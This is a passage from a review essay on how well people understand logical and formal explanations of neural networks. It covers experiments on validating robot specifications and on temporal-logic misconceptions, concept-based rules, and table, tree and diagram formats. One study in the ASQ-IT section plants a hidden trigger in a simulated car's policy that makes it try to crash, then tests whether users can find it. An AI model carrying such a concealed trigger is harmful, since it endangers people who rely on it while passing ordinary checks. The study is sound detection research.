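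A control group answered without drawing paths. The other two groups had to draw three paths that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met the specification and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected it if it broke the specification. The other group received no such feedback.

The control group was right 62 per cent of the time, the group that drew without feedback 66 per cent, and the group that drew with feedback 67 per cent. These differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Each group had only about 13 to 15 people after the researchers removed those who had given up. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of scores suggests that drawing with feedback could have made people anything from 6 percentage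 points worse to 16 points better. Drawing therefore did not solve the problem in one session, but the experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

The paths people drew help to explain why drawing did so little. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate, which means many people had misread it. But people could also read a specification correctly and still misjudge it. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They had found winning paths that the specification allowed and missed the losing ones.

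One participant described a better method: imagine that the robot is "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. The task logically requires this kind of search for counterexamples. The researchers suggest that people trained to look for loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, might do better than experts in logic. They also suggest having a computer find borderline cases and show them to the reader.

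The 65 per cent average in this experiment is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent figure, so the difference does not by itself show a large improvement.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected from guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
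| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

People beat random guessing by 12 percentage points in the first experiment and by 15 in the second. In the first, people who saw that a specification was invalid still lost the point if they chose the wrong reason, which cannot happen in a test with two answers. The second experiment used longer specifications and left out people who had given up, so even these margins are only roughly comparable.

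The second experiment did not clearly repeat every finding of the first. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so the tendency to answer "valid" is less well established than the low accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods also had no significant effect, but only seven participants rated themselves as familiar.

### Matching one behaviour to a formula

A defender of logical rules could reply that validation is an unusually hard test, and that people understand formulas well enough when they apply them to one case at a time. Support for this comes from surveys on linear temporal logic, an older and simpler language with operators for "always", "eventually", "in the next step" and "until", but without clock times attached.

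*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who already knew the language. Participants matched formulas to short sequences of events and translated between formulas and English in both directions. The team began the surveys after two of its members attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the language, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

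In later surveys, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave the same three tasks to more varied groups. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers they report for each task in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*.

| Group | Matching | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with lectures on the logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students with lectures on the logic, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
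| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Students on the same course after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Not all the groups answered the same questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but matching was the easiest of the three tasks for every group. Trained people rarely got it wrong, and beginners were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The high error rates in the last column matter more to engineers, who have to write formulas, than to people who only need to read rules extracted from a network.

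Many of the errors followed a pattern, such as misreading "until". "Red until green" means that the red light stays on until the green one comes on, and that the green one does eventually come on. About half of the students in one of the earlier surveys missed the second part when they translated such formulas into English. Some people also thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula does not require. More practice may correct such errors. Brown PLT's *LTL Tutor* is a teaching program that models common misconceptions and adapts its exercises to the learner. The robot experiment of 2024 did not use "until", so this misunderstanding cannot explain its results.

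Siu and colleagues reanalysed the matching data from the 2022 surveys and found signs of the same bias towards answering "yes". People were clearly right more often than wrong in every comparison except one, in which a group of 11 students had to recognise sequences that did not match the formula. Even with one sequence to check, noticing a mismatch seems to be harder than confirming a match.

### Drawing conclusions from a rule

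Another reply is that people trained in a formal notation should reason more carefully with it than with everyday language. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested this with Z, a notation for describing what software should do. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, summarises the four experiments. The 120 participants all knew Z, had used it for almost five years on average, and had no time limit.

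One experiment was about if-then rules, the form that explanations of networks usually take. Suppose that a rule guarantees the class "high risk" for every patient who fits its conditions. There are four conclusions that someone might draw:

- This patient fits the conditions, so the class is high risk.
- This patient's class is low risk, so the patient does not fit the conditions.
- This patient does not fit the conditions, so the class is low risk.
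- This patient's class is high risk, so the patient fits the conditions.

The first two are correct, but the last two are fallacies because a patient can be classified as high risk for some other reason. Participants chose among four conclusions, one of which was that nothing followed.

They drew the first kind of conclusion correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the second kind 83 per cent. Depending on how the rule used "not", up to 30 per cent committed the third, a fallacy, and up to 45 per cent committed the fourth, also a fallacy. Anyone who reads a formal explanation risks making either mistake. A doctor who commits the third would wrongly reassure patients who do not fit the rule.

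Participants were right 90 per cent of the time when the rules concerned realistic subjects such as a library database or a nuclear reactor, and 79 per cent when they concerned colours and shapes. But on many tasks in the other three experiments, the group with abstract rules did better, so meaningful content does not always help. More experienced users made fewer errors in the experiment on if-then rules.

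The same data suggest that rewording a rule without changing its logical meaning can make it easier to use. One specification stated that if a missile is not at its target, the report is "miss". The reader has to reason backwards to conclude from a report of "hit" that the missile is at its target. A statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that an expert would fail to draw this conclusion 4.4 per cent of the time. The predicted failure rate is 0.5 per cent if the rule states the conclusion directly. Vinter and colleagues did not test these predictions on new readers.

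### Formulas paired with examples

The most encouraging results come from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a tool that lets people use temporal logic without seeing a formula. People use it to explore how a neural network drives a simulated car on a motorway. They choose conditions from menus, for instance that the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind a car the whole time. The system turns these choices into a formula, searches a library of recorded drives for stretches that satisfy it, and plays them as video clips.

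The researchers recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six questions with four options each. They matched video clips to queries, written descriptions to queries, and queries to written descriptions. About 90 per cent of participants were right on four of the questions, and on all six they did significantly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

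This result does not contradict the robot experiments. The queries were short and followed a fixed pattern, and participants had to recognise the best match among four options, not decide whether everything a query allowed was acceptable. They had also passed quizzes on the material and could keep experimenting with the tool while they answered.

Most errors had two sources. Some people confused being behind a car with having a car behind them. Others misunderstood the condition on what happened between the start and end of the clip, and usually ignored it. This part of the query most needs temporal logic, so some people had trouble with the logic itself, even with menus and videos.

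In a second study, 13 graduate students with some knowledge of AI looked for a fault that the researchers had planted. The car drove normally until it met a particular condition, such as being in lane 2 above another car on the screen, and then began trying to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 as they tested their guesses, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The groups were small and had very different scores at the start, so this is only weak evidence that ASQ-IT leads to better answers.

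The interviews were more informative than the scores. Students who used ASQ-IT could ask for cases that would prove them wrong, and six of the eight revised their first guess. Those who saw the fixed clips complained that they could not do this. Specialists may benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a program that shows example signals for a formula. Its developers intended it for beginners but found it useful themselves, despite their background in logic.

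ASQ-IT searches only recorded drives, so finding no clip of a crash does not prove that the car would never crash. The person also has to think of the right query. A proven rule covers unrecorded situations and needs no query, but the person reading it may overlook some of the behaviour it allows.

### From robots to rules about networks

More recent work has not settled how well people can validate formulas. The nearest experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), asked 86 people whether logical statements accurately described what a piece of code does, and how confident they were in each answer. It concluded that programmers judge these statements poorly and are overconfident, which matches what Siu and colleagues found among people familiar with formal methods. Other researchers still rely on opinions. For *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that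 writes formal specifications for programs, 17 graduate students rated how much the specifications helped them understand the code, and the ratings were good.

None of these participants worked with a rule extracted from a neural network, but judging such a rule has the same logical form as their task. A doctor who approves a proven rule for "high risk" after thinking of three typical patients makes the same mistake as someone who approves a specification because of three winning paths.

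The doctor's task is easier in some ways, because the heart-attack network takes a single set of measurements, so its rules contain no "always" or "eventually". The doctor also knows a great deal about heart disease, while the participants in the robot experiments had only just learned the game. But those participants could see the map, and their specifications referred to places on it, while the 51-term formulas for the heart-attack network are harder to picture because a single term can mix all the patient's measurements. People therefore seem unlikely to validate such formulas more accurately than they validated the robot specifications, although they might well do so for a rule with two plain conditions.

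The results apply most directly to temporal formulas that a computer has learned from data. Siu and colleagues quote one from a published paper as a simple case. It describes a moving object with three measurements, z, v and y, and has two alternatives:

- z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and v stays at 3.31 or above from time 473 to 490.
- z does not stay below 1.69 for the whole of that first period, and y is below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491.

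Someone could check one recorded movement against this formula in a few minutes. It is much harder to describe all the movements that satisfy it, or to explain why the limit is 1.69. Papers still present such formulas as readable. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns them from wireless network measurements and describes them as specifications that network operators can "validate, understand, and act upon". It reports that the formulas are accurate and have low complexity, but the formulas that people struggled to validate in the robot experiments were also short.

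## Rules stated in human concepts instead of raw inputs

A formal explanation of one handwritten digit can list the exact brightness of 181 pixels, whereas a person explaining why a photograph shows a bird is more likely to mention wings and a beak. Defenders of logical rules can argue that people struggle with the vocabulary of the rules, not with their logic. If researchers replace pixels with concepts people already use, a rule with two or three conditions might be enough.

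Rules can be hard to understand even when they use familiar concepts. The heart-attack network's features, such as age and cholesterol, are familiar, yet Labbaf and colleagues' formulas for it had 51 terms on average. In the robot experiments, people misjudged specifications that referred to places they could see on a map. Stating rules in human concepts should help most with inputs such as images, where a single feature means almost nothing.

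### How a Logic Explained Network produces a rule

Ciravegna and colleagues designed Logic Explained Networks to take scores for human concepts as inputs. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step version. An invented bird classifier with three concepts (wings, beak and fur) illustrates the steps.

1. A concept detector, which is an ordinary neural network, looks at the photograph and gives each concept a score from 0 to 1. A pigeon might get 0.9 for wings, 0.8 for a beak and 0.1 for fur.
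2. The classifier works out how important each concept is. For concept j, it adds up the absolute values of the weights that lead from that concept into the classifier. Call this sum γⱼ and the largest such sum γₘₐₓ. The importance of the concept is exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), where τ is a number that the researcher chooses. If the sums are 4 for wings, 4 for beak and 1 for fur, and τ is 1, the importances are 1, 1 and 0.05. The classifier multiplies each concept's score by its importance, so fur hardly affects the answer. Training also penalises the classifier for spreading importance over many concepts.
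3. A program drops every concept whose importance is below 0.5, and rounds the remaining scores and the classifier's answer to 0 or 1. Each photograph then becomes one row of a truth table.
4. The program joins the concepts in each "bird" row with "and", and joins different rows with "or". A standard algorithm can shorten the result. For example, "person and nose, or nose and not person" becomes "nose".

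For four photographs, the truth table might look like this:

| Photograph | Wings | Beak | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turtle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the pigeon's row has the answer "bird", so the rule is "if it has wings and a beak, it is a bird".

This rule is not a formal explanation. The truth table contains only combinations that occur in the data, and 20 concepts have more than a million possible combinations. Rounding also loses information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1 although the classifier may treat them differently. The program keeps formulas short by starting with the rows that apply to the most examples and adding others only while they make the formula more accurate. Barbiero and colleagues therefore measured fidelity instead of proving the rules.

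On unseen data, fidelity (how often the rules agreed with the classifier) was 99.9 per cent for photographs of 200 bird species, 99.6 per cent for deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, 91 per cent for classifying countries as electoral democracies, and 79 per cent for predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover. If the bird figure averages yes-or-no answers for each species, a rule that never applied would still score about 99.5 per cent, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

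The rules also varied from one training run to the next. Barbiero and colleagues trained each network five times on different parts of the data and measured how consistently the same concepts appeared in the formulas. The score was 100 per cent for odd and even digits but only 36 per cent for birds and 29 per cent for patients. Two networks that do the same task can therefore have rather different explanations. Barbiero and colleagues also assumed, from research into working memory, that laypeople can handle formulas of up to about nine terms, but they did not test this on readers.

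### Attaching concepts to an existing network

For images, a Logic Explained Network requires people to choose the concepts in advance and label examples of them. NeuroLogic starts with the units of an existing network and then looks for their meaning. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to ResNet, a well-known type of image classifier.

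NeuroLogic first records how each unit usually behaves for images of a class, which is called the activation pattern of that class. A unit might count as active for dogs if it is active for at least 95 per cent of dog images, inactive if it is inactive for at least 95 per cent, and undecided otherwise. NeuroLogic then uses thresholds on the units that contribute most to recognising dogs to form a rule such as "if units 12, 40 and 77 are above their thresholds, it is a dog". A reader cannot interpret this rule without knowing what the units detect.

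To put a rule's conditions into words, NeuroLogic searches for image regions whose removal makes one of the conditions false. It collects these regions from many images, and a person names what they have in common. Geng and colleagues used this method to obtain a rule that ResNet classifies an image as a dog if it contains a nose, legs and ears. The words in the rule are one person's interpretation of the image fragments. Someone might label a unit "ears" when it actually responds to any pointed, furry shape, and the mistake would not make the rule any harder to read.

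*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this manual step. An abductive explanation is usually a minimal list of feature values that guarantees the class. The paper adapts this to a minimal set of concepts that preserves the class when the researcher erases all the others from the network's internal representation of the image. The explanation may be just "harbour" for a ship or "forest" for a deer.

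The representation is a long list of numbers, and each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. To find the direction for "forest", the researchers give captions such as "a photo of a forest" to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's numbers and those of the network they want to explain. One of their methods for erasing a concept reduces the concept's score to zero while changing the numbers as little as possible.

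Most of the resulting explanations contain eight concepts or fewer, chosen from vocabularies of 150 to 300 words. Canizales and colleagues use eight as a yardstick because people in an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation. The largest group in that study preferred fewer than 16. However, one of the three search methods Canizales and colleagues used looks only for explanations with one or two concepts, which probably makes the typical length seem shorter than it is.

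A single image can also have many short explanations. For correctly classified cars, one search method found an average of 548 per photograph, so a reader who sees only one, such as "taxi", misses the rest. To reduce the number, Canizales and colleagues look for a few explanations that apply to many images. In each of the four groups of images they discuss in most detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one of the erasure methods.

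The explanations of Canizales and colleagues are not proven in the way that VeriX's pixel explanations are. A proof would require the class to stay the same for every combination of the other concepts, but with 300 concepts there are too many combinations to check. The researchers check only the case where all the other concepts are erased, and assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original class. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The class stayed the same in 99 per cent of the checks for one group of images, but in only 53 per cent for another.

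### Tests with people

In *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) compared concept rules with LIME's feature weights. Their classifiers assigned tags such as "C#", a programming language, to questions from the website Stack Overflow. The concepts were words that might appear in the question.

They first had to correct a fault in the original method. It explained one C# tag with the formula "not 'C#' and '.NET'", as if the absence of the word "C#" were a reason for the tag. The improved version reverses each condition in turn and drops it if the model then becomes more certain of the tag, which in this case leaves only ".NET".

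In the survey, 26 students and researchers used both kinds of explanation. Half had experience in machine learning, and another ten in computer science. In one task, they looked for a word that was misleading a classifier that had been trained to associate "add" with C#. In another, they chose which of two classifiers would do better on new data.

| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with formulas |
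|---|---|---|
| Find the misleading word | 61.5% (16 people) | 84.6% (22 people) |
| Choose the better classifier | 50.0% (13 people) | 73.1% (19 people) |

With LIME, people chose the better classifier no more often than chance. In each task, six more people succeeded with the formulas than with LIME, but the survey was small. Either difference would be significant in a standard paired test only if nobody succeeded with LIME but failed with the formula. For single predictions, people found LIME's explanations and the formulas about equally easy to understand.

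The result may also be due more to the content of the formulas than to their logical form. In a separate test without people, Jain and colleagues added misleading features to the training data and checked whether each method's explanations revealed them. In the harder version, the improved formulas did so in 80 per cent of trials, the original formulas, which were also logical, in 10 per cent, and LIME in at most 5 per cent.

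The survey provides little evidence about image networks. Its classifiers were support vector machines, not neural networks, and a program can check without error whether a word appears in a text, whereas recognising wings in a photograph is much less certain.

*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces SELOR, which replaces a neural network's last layer with a component that generates a short rule for each input, such as "'awesome' appears at least twice and 'tasty' at least once". SELOR then predicts the class from the rule alone, based on how reliably such rules indicate that class in the training data.

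Lee and colleagues evaluated human precision, their term for how much people agree with a model's reasons. Nine native English speakers judged explanations for 50 reviews of local businesses and 50 predictions of people's income. The table shows the percentage of explanations they considered good.

| Method | Reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 42.7% |
| Anchors | 84.4% | 52.7% |

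The researchers showed every explanation as a plain list of features, so these figures are not evidence that people understand rules better than weights. The figures also measure plausibility, because a good explanation had to lead naturally to the prediction. For example, "amazing, are" counted as a good explanation for a positive review even though "are" is irrelevant.

Another example from Lee and colleagues shows that an implausible explanation can still be a true account of what a model relies on. They noticed that SELOR often used the word "vegas" to judge whether a review was positive, which seemed unreasonable, so they removed the word from its vocabulary. Accuracy on the 169 affected reviews rose from 89.9 to 90.5 per cent, a gain of one review, but SELOR began to misclassify a positive review in which "vegas" may have been the most useful clue.

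In a smaller study, three people guessed the class from the explanation alone, which is closer to a simulation task. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the model, they scored 73 with SELOR's explanations and 54 with those of a model that gives weights to features. With SELOR, the score was 90 when the model was most confident and 53 when it was least confident. This is better evidence that the explanations convey the model's answer, but the sample was tiny and the study compared two different models.

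### Errors in detectors and labels

Every concept rule about images depends on a detector that detects whether each concept is present. In a Logic Explained Network, the detector is another neural network, whose weights are as unreadable as any other network's. The rule explains how the classifier gets from concepts to a class, but not how the detector gets from pixels to concepts, so the rule is only as reliable as the detector.

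Suppose that the rule "if it has wings, a beak and feathers, it is a bird" is always right about animals. Three detectors each judge one concept correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are correct is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

At least one detector is wrong in about one in seven photographs. If the photograph shows a bird with all three features, a single missed feature makes the rule fail. If it shows a dog, a detector that wrongly detects a beak does not change the result, because the other two conditions are still false.

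The problem grows with the number of concepts. With eight detectors of the same quality, all are correct only 66 per cent of the time. To raise this to 95 per cent, each detector would have to be right 99.4 per cent of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a dark photograph may cause errors in several detectors at once. For three detectors, the 86 per cent figure could rise to 95 per cent if the errors always coincide, or fall to 85 per cent if they never do.

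Such errors do not make a Logic Explained Network's rule false about the network. If the detector mistakes a kite for a bird's wings, the classifier receives a high score for wings and acts on it, as the rule predicts. But the accurate version of the rule is "if the detector reports wings and a beak, the class is bird". Shortening this to "if it has wings and a beak" turns a statement about a detector's output into one about an animal. Barbiero and colleagues' fidelity figures do not cover this mistake, because they compare the formula with a classifier that receives the same concept scores.

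A solver also cannot prove the shortened version, because it would need a definition of "has wings" in terms of pixels. Researchers train detectors because nobody can write such a definition. They can only measure how often a detector agrees with people's labels on a sample of images, and formal explanations were supposed to improve on that kind of evidence.

A detector can also be consistent but have the wrong label. Canizales and colleagues found some labels that are hard to take literally. For one network, the most common explanation of correctly classified cats was "milk", which applied to 57 per cent of them. For another, which classifies satellite images, the explanations of annual crop fields included "modest", "memorial" and "jacket", each of which applied to at least 88 per cent of the images. Both were VGG19 networks, and the researchers suggest that poor translation between VGG19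 and CLIP may have caused the odd explanations. If so, the words partly reflect errors in translation rather than the network's reasons.

A rule can mislead readers even when its concepts have sensible labels. Canizales and colleagues found sets of concepts, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, whose erasure from a network's internal representation changed the class. But when they used an image generator to remove the corresponding objects from the photographs, 96 per cent of the edited images kept their original class. The network's representation still contained the concepts, probably because it derived them from the rest of the picture. A reader who learns that "sea" is necessary for the class "ship" would expect the network to misclassify a ship on a white background, and would usually be wrong.

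Replacing pixels with concepts therefore makes rules easier to read but adds a source of error that the rule does not show. To judge a concept rule, people need to know the rule's fidelity, each detector's accuracy and how its label was tested.

### Text descriptions of language models

A fixed vocabulary of a few hundred concepts cannot cover all the subjects that language models deal with. One alternative is to describe the models' internal activity in ordinary sentences. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that their units produce. A person can ask these questions in plain English without choosing the concepts beforehand.

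These answers are even easier to read than rules, but they raise the same problem as concept detectors. A neural network produces the description, and a fluent sentence may not match the activity it is meant to describe. A sentence is also harder to check than a rule. A computer can apply "wings and beak" to thousands of images and count the disagreements, but someone has to turn a free description into a testable prediction first.

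## The same rules shown as tables, diagrams or prose

Putting a rule into human concepts changes what the rule is about. A more modest remedy is to keep every condition and change only how the rule is presented, whether as a table, a diagram or prose. If the new version covers exactly the same inputs, any proof of the original still holds for it and its fidelity stays the same. Better presentation could then make an exact rule easier to use without making it less accurate.

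### Equal information and equal effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, called two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could reconstruct each from the other. The representations are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other.

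Here are three invented rules for the heart-attack network:

- If age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 300, the class is high risk.
- If blood pressure is over 160, cholesterol is over 280 and age is over 50, the class is high risk.
- If maximum heart rate is over 150 and age is 45 or under, the class is low risk.

An aligned table gives each feature its own column. A blank cell means that the rule accepts any value.

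| Rule | Age | Cholesterol | Blood pressure | Maximum heart rate | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 60 | over 300 | | | high risk |
| 2 | over 50 | over 280 | over 160 | | high risk |
| 3 | 45 or under | | | over 150 | low risk |

The two versions contain the same information, but they differ in how easily a reader can use it. Suppose a doctor wants to know which rules could apply to a 55-year-old. The age condition is in a different place in each sentence, but in the table the doctor can look down one column and see that only rule 2 is possible. For someone who wants to know what rule 3 requires, the sentence is at least as good, because in the table the reader has to skip two blank cells.

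Larkin and Simon divide the reader's work into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (noticing that they match something the reader knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). Readers search a list of sentences line by line, which takes longer as the list grows. In a diagram, items that belong together are often next to each other. An aligned table counts as a diagram by their definition, because it organises information by position in two dimensions.

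They expected the format to affect search and recognition strongly, but inference much less. If they are right, a table should help people find the conditions on cholesterol, but do little to help them decide whether "high risk" is acceptable for every patient who fits a rule.

A diagram also helps only people who know how to use it. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear path towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees some empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the knowledge to reason from them. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) points out that their argument rests on a computer model of problem solving. The argument therefore gives reasons to expect an effect on readers but does not measure one.

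### Why "or" is hard to draw

Pictures are worse than sentences at leaving details unspecified. Stenning and Oberlander (1995), in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning*, build their theory on this property, which they call specificity. In the earlier *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (1992), they illustrate it with an example from the philosopher George Berkeley. The word "triangle" covers every kind of triangle, but a drawn triangle has to be equilateral, isosceles or irregular. They argue that specificity makes drawings easier to reason with, but a drawing can hinder reasoning when the task needs an abstraction that the drawing cannot express.

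"Or" can be hard to show in a single diagram. Euler's circles, a traditional way to teach logic, represent each group as a circle. For the rule "every patient who fits these conditions is classified as high risk", the circle of patients who fit goes inside a larger circle of high-risk patients. But "either all of these patients are high risk or none of them are" needs two pictures, one with the small circle inside the large one and another with the circles apart. Stenning and Oberlander say that their method suits arguments about "all" and "some", but not arguments that depend on "or".

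Even the simple rule needs a drawing convention, because it is still true if nobody outside the small circle is high risk, in which case the two circles would coincide. Stenning and Oberlander therefore draw the version with the most kinds of individual and shade only the regions that must contain someone. A viewer who does not know this will take the unshaded ring around the small circle as proof that other high-risk patients exist.

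The circles might still keep readers from concluding from a rule's outcome that its conditions must hold, a mistake many of Vinter's participants made. Readers can easily see in the picture that a high-risk patient could be outside the small circle.

Negating a single condition causes less trouble, because every point on the page is either inside or outside a circle. Negating a combination, such as "not both over 60 and with cholesterol over 300", is harder because it amounts to an "or". *Information enforcement and learning with interactive graphical systems* reports studies of students that cast doubt on specificity as a guide to designing graphics for teaching, so the most specific notation may not always be the best for learners.

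Tables and trees can express "or", but often only with repetition. In an aligned table, "and" links the cells in a row and "or" links rows that have the same class, so "age over 60 or cholesterol over 300" takes two rows. If a rule joins ten such conditions with "and", a sentence can list all 20 options, but the table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows.

A decision tree tests one condition at a time. For the rule "high risk if A and B, or if C and D", a tree that starts with A has to test C and D in two places, once for patients without A and once for patients who have A but not B. Mues, Baesens and colleagues describe this repetition of identical branches as one of the main drawbacks of trees, because the tree may become too large for the experts who have to validate it. With ten such pairs of conditions, a tree that checks one pair after another contains 2,046 tests. A decision diagram needs only 20,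 because it draws each repeated part once and lets several arrows lead to it. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, redrew rules extracted from a neural network as decision tables and decision diagrams, and offered the diagrams as the more concise alternative.

However, a longer format can be better for finding gaps and conflicts. A full decision table has an entry for every combination of conditions, so it exposes combinations that have no class or two conflicting ones. Vanthienen, Mues and Timmermans show how to build a complete and consistent table automatically, even from extracted patterns that contain anomalies.

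The three invented rules divide age into four ranges, cholesterol into three, and blood pressure and heart rate into two each, which makes 48 combinations. The rules give a class for only 16 of them. The list of sentences does not draw attention to the other 32, and a reader could easily assume that anyone who does not fit a high-risk rule is at low risk.

### Tables, trees and text compared

Experiments on these formats have had conflicting results. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared all three formats and found that people did best with tables. The participants were 42 graduate business students and doctoral researchers, according to *Editable Machine Learning Models?*, a later paper about software for such experiments.

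*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes two studies with different results. In one, people simulated investment strategies and did better with trees than with tables. In the other, people had to identify the conditions for a particular action and did better with structured text than with either trees or tables. Both results could hold if each format makes a different kind of search easy, but they make it unsafe to conclude that tables are best in general. In the first robot experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between formulas, English text and trees.

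Yuan and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, also reported in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021). They recruited 338 people online and gave them 18 rules over eight features, with at most three conditions per rule. Each feature was low, medium or high, and each rule predicted a high or low risk of an invented disease.

Each person saw one of four displays. The baseline was an ordinary list of written rules. The other three put each feature in its own column and showed the values as text, small graphics that used position and colour, or both. Everyone watched a four-minute video and had to pass a quiz before going on.

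People answered five scored questions of each of two types, and every question had three possible answers. One type involved going from features to predictions, such as finding the most common prediction among the rules that fit someone with high calcium. The other involved going from predictions to features, such as finding the most common value of magnesium among the rules that predict high risk. The analysis covers the 303 people who remained after the researchers excluded those who answered implausibly fast or very slowly.

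The table shows how much less time people took per question than they did with the baseline. With the baseline, they averaged more than 40 seconds on the first type of question and about 40 on the second.

| Display | People | From features to predictions | From predictions to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns with text | 78 | 18.4 seconds less | 7.4 seconds less |
| Columns with graphics | 75 | 19.4 seconds less | 11.5 seconds less |
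| Columns with both | 77 | 18.6 seconds less | 9.9 seconds less |

Aligning the features therefore cut the time spent on the first type of question by almost half. Replacing the text with graphics saved only one more second on that type, and about four seconds on the second. Yuan and colleagues had expected the combination of text and graphics to be the fastest, but it wasn't. They suggest that people may have spent extra time reading the text.

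The effect of graphics is less certain than that of alignment. The paper gives margins of error only for comparisons with the baseline, not between the aligned displays. No group saw graphics without alignment, so the experiment cannot show whether graphics would make people faster with an ordinary list.

Accuracy with each aligned display was within three percentage points of the baseline, and every group scored close to 100 per cent on the first type of question. Yuan and colleagues had expected such small differences because they designed the tasks to measure speed.

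With enough time, people who had passed the training could find and compare conditions in 18 written rules almost without error. But because nearly everyone got full marks, the test could not show which display prevents more mistakes. A difference might appear with longer rule sets, harder questions or a time limit.

The questions also tested only part of understanding a rule. People searched for matching rules and counted their outcomes, but they did not have to judge whether a prediction was acceptable or notice that no rule applied to a patient. Larkin and Simon would predict the large gain in speed because the task consists mostly of search. That gain does not imply a similar one in validation.

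The rules came from real data on diabetes, with features such as age and body mass index. In a pilot study with the real names, people could guess the answers by intuition and barely looked at the display. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the feature names with names of minerals, so that only someone who read the rules could answer.

This made the comparison between displays fairer, but less like real use. A doctor who reads that young patients are at high risk of diabetes can suspect a mistake, which nobody could do with a rule about magnesium. But a doctor with strong expectations may skim a rule and miss a condition that contradicts them. The pilot suggests that this is a genuine risk, and that better presentation alone might not get people to read the rule.

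The ratings of effort are hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues write that people found the baseline slightly more effortful, but they also state that 1 meant high effort and 5 meant low effort. On that scale, the reported differences, all less than a third of a point, would mean that the aligned displays took slightly more effort.

Aligned columns work because each condition in these rules concerns one feature, as it does in abductive and interval explanations. But in the formulas that Labbaf and colleagues computed, a single inequality can involve all 13 measurements. A table could still show these formulas, with a row for each inequality, a column for each feature and the weights in the cells. A reader could then find all the weights for cholesterol at once, but would have to multiply and add along each row to learn whether a patient fits the formula.

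### Drawing the rules that imitate a network

Displays can also show information that a plain list of rules leaves out. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents an interactive display for rules that imitate a network. Each row is a rule and each column is a feature. Where a rule has a condition on a feature, the cell contains a small chart of how that feature's values are distributed in the data, with a grey box marking the range the rule accepts.

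The rules form an ordered list, and a stream down the left side shows the cases that no rule has caught yet. A branch leaves the stream at each rule, and its width shows how many cases the rule catches. On the right, a number from 0 to 100 gives the rule's fidelity, in green above 80, yellow from 50 to 80 and red below 50. Striped boxes mark the cases the network got wrong.

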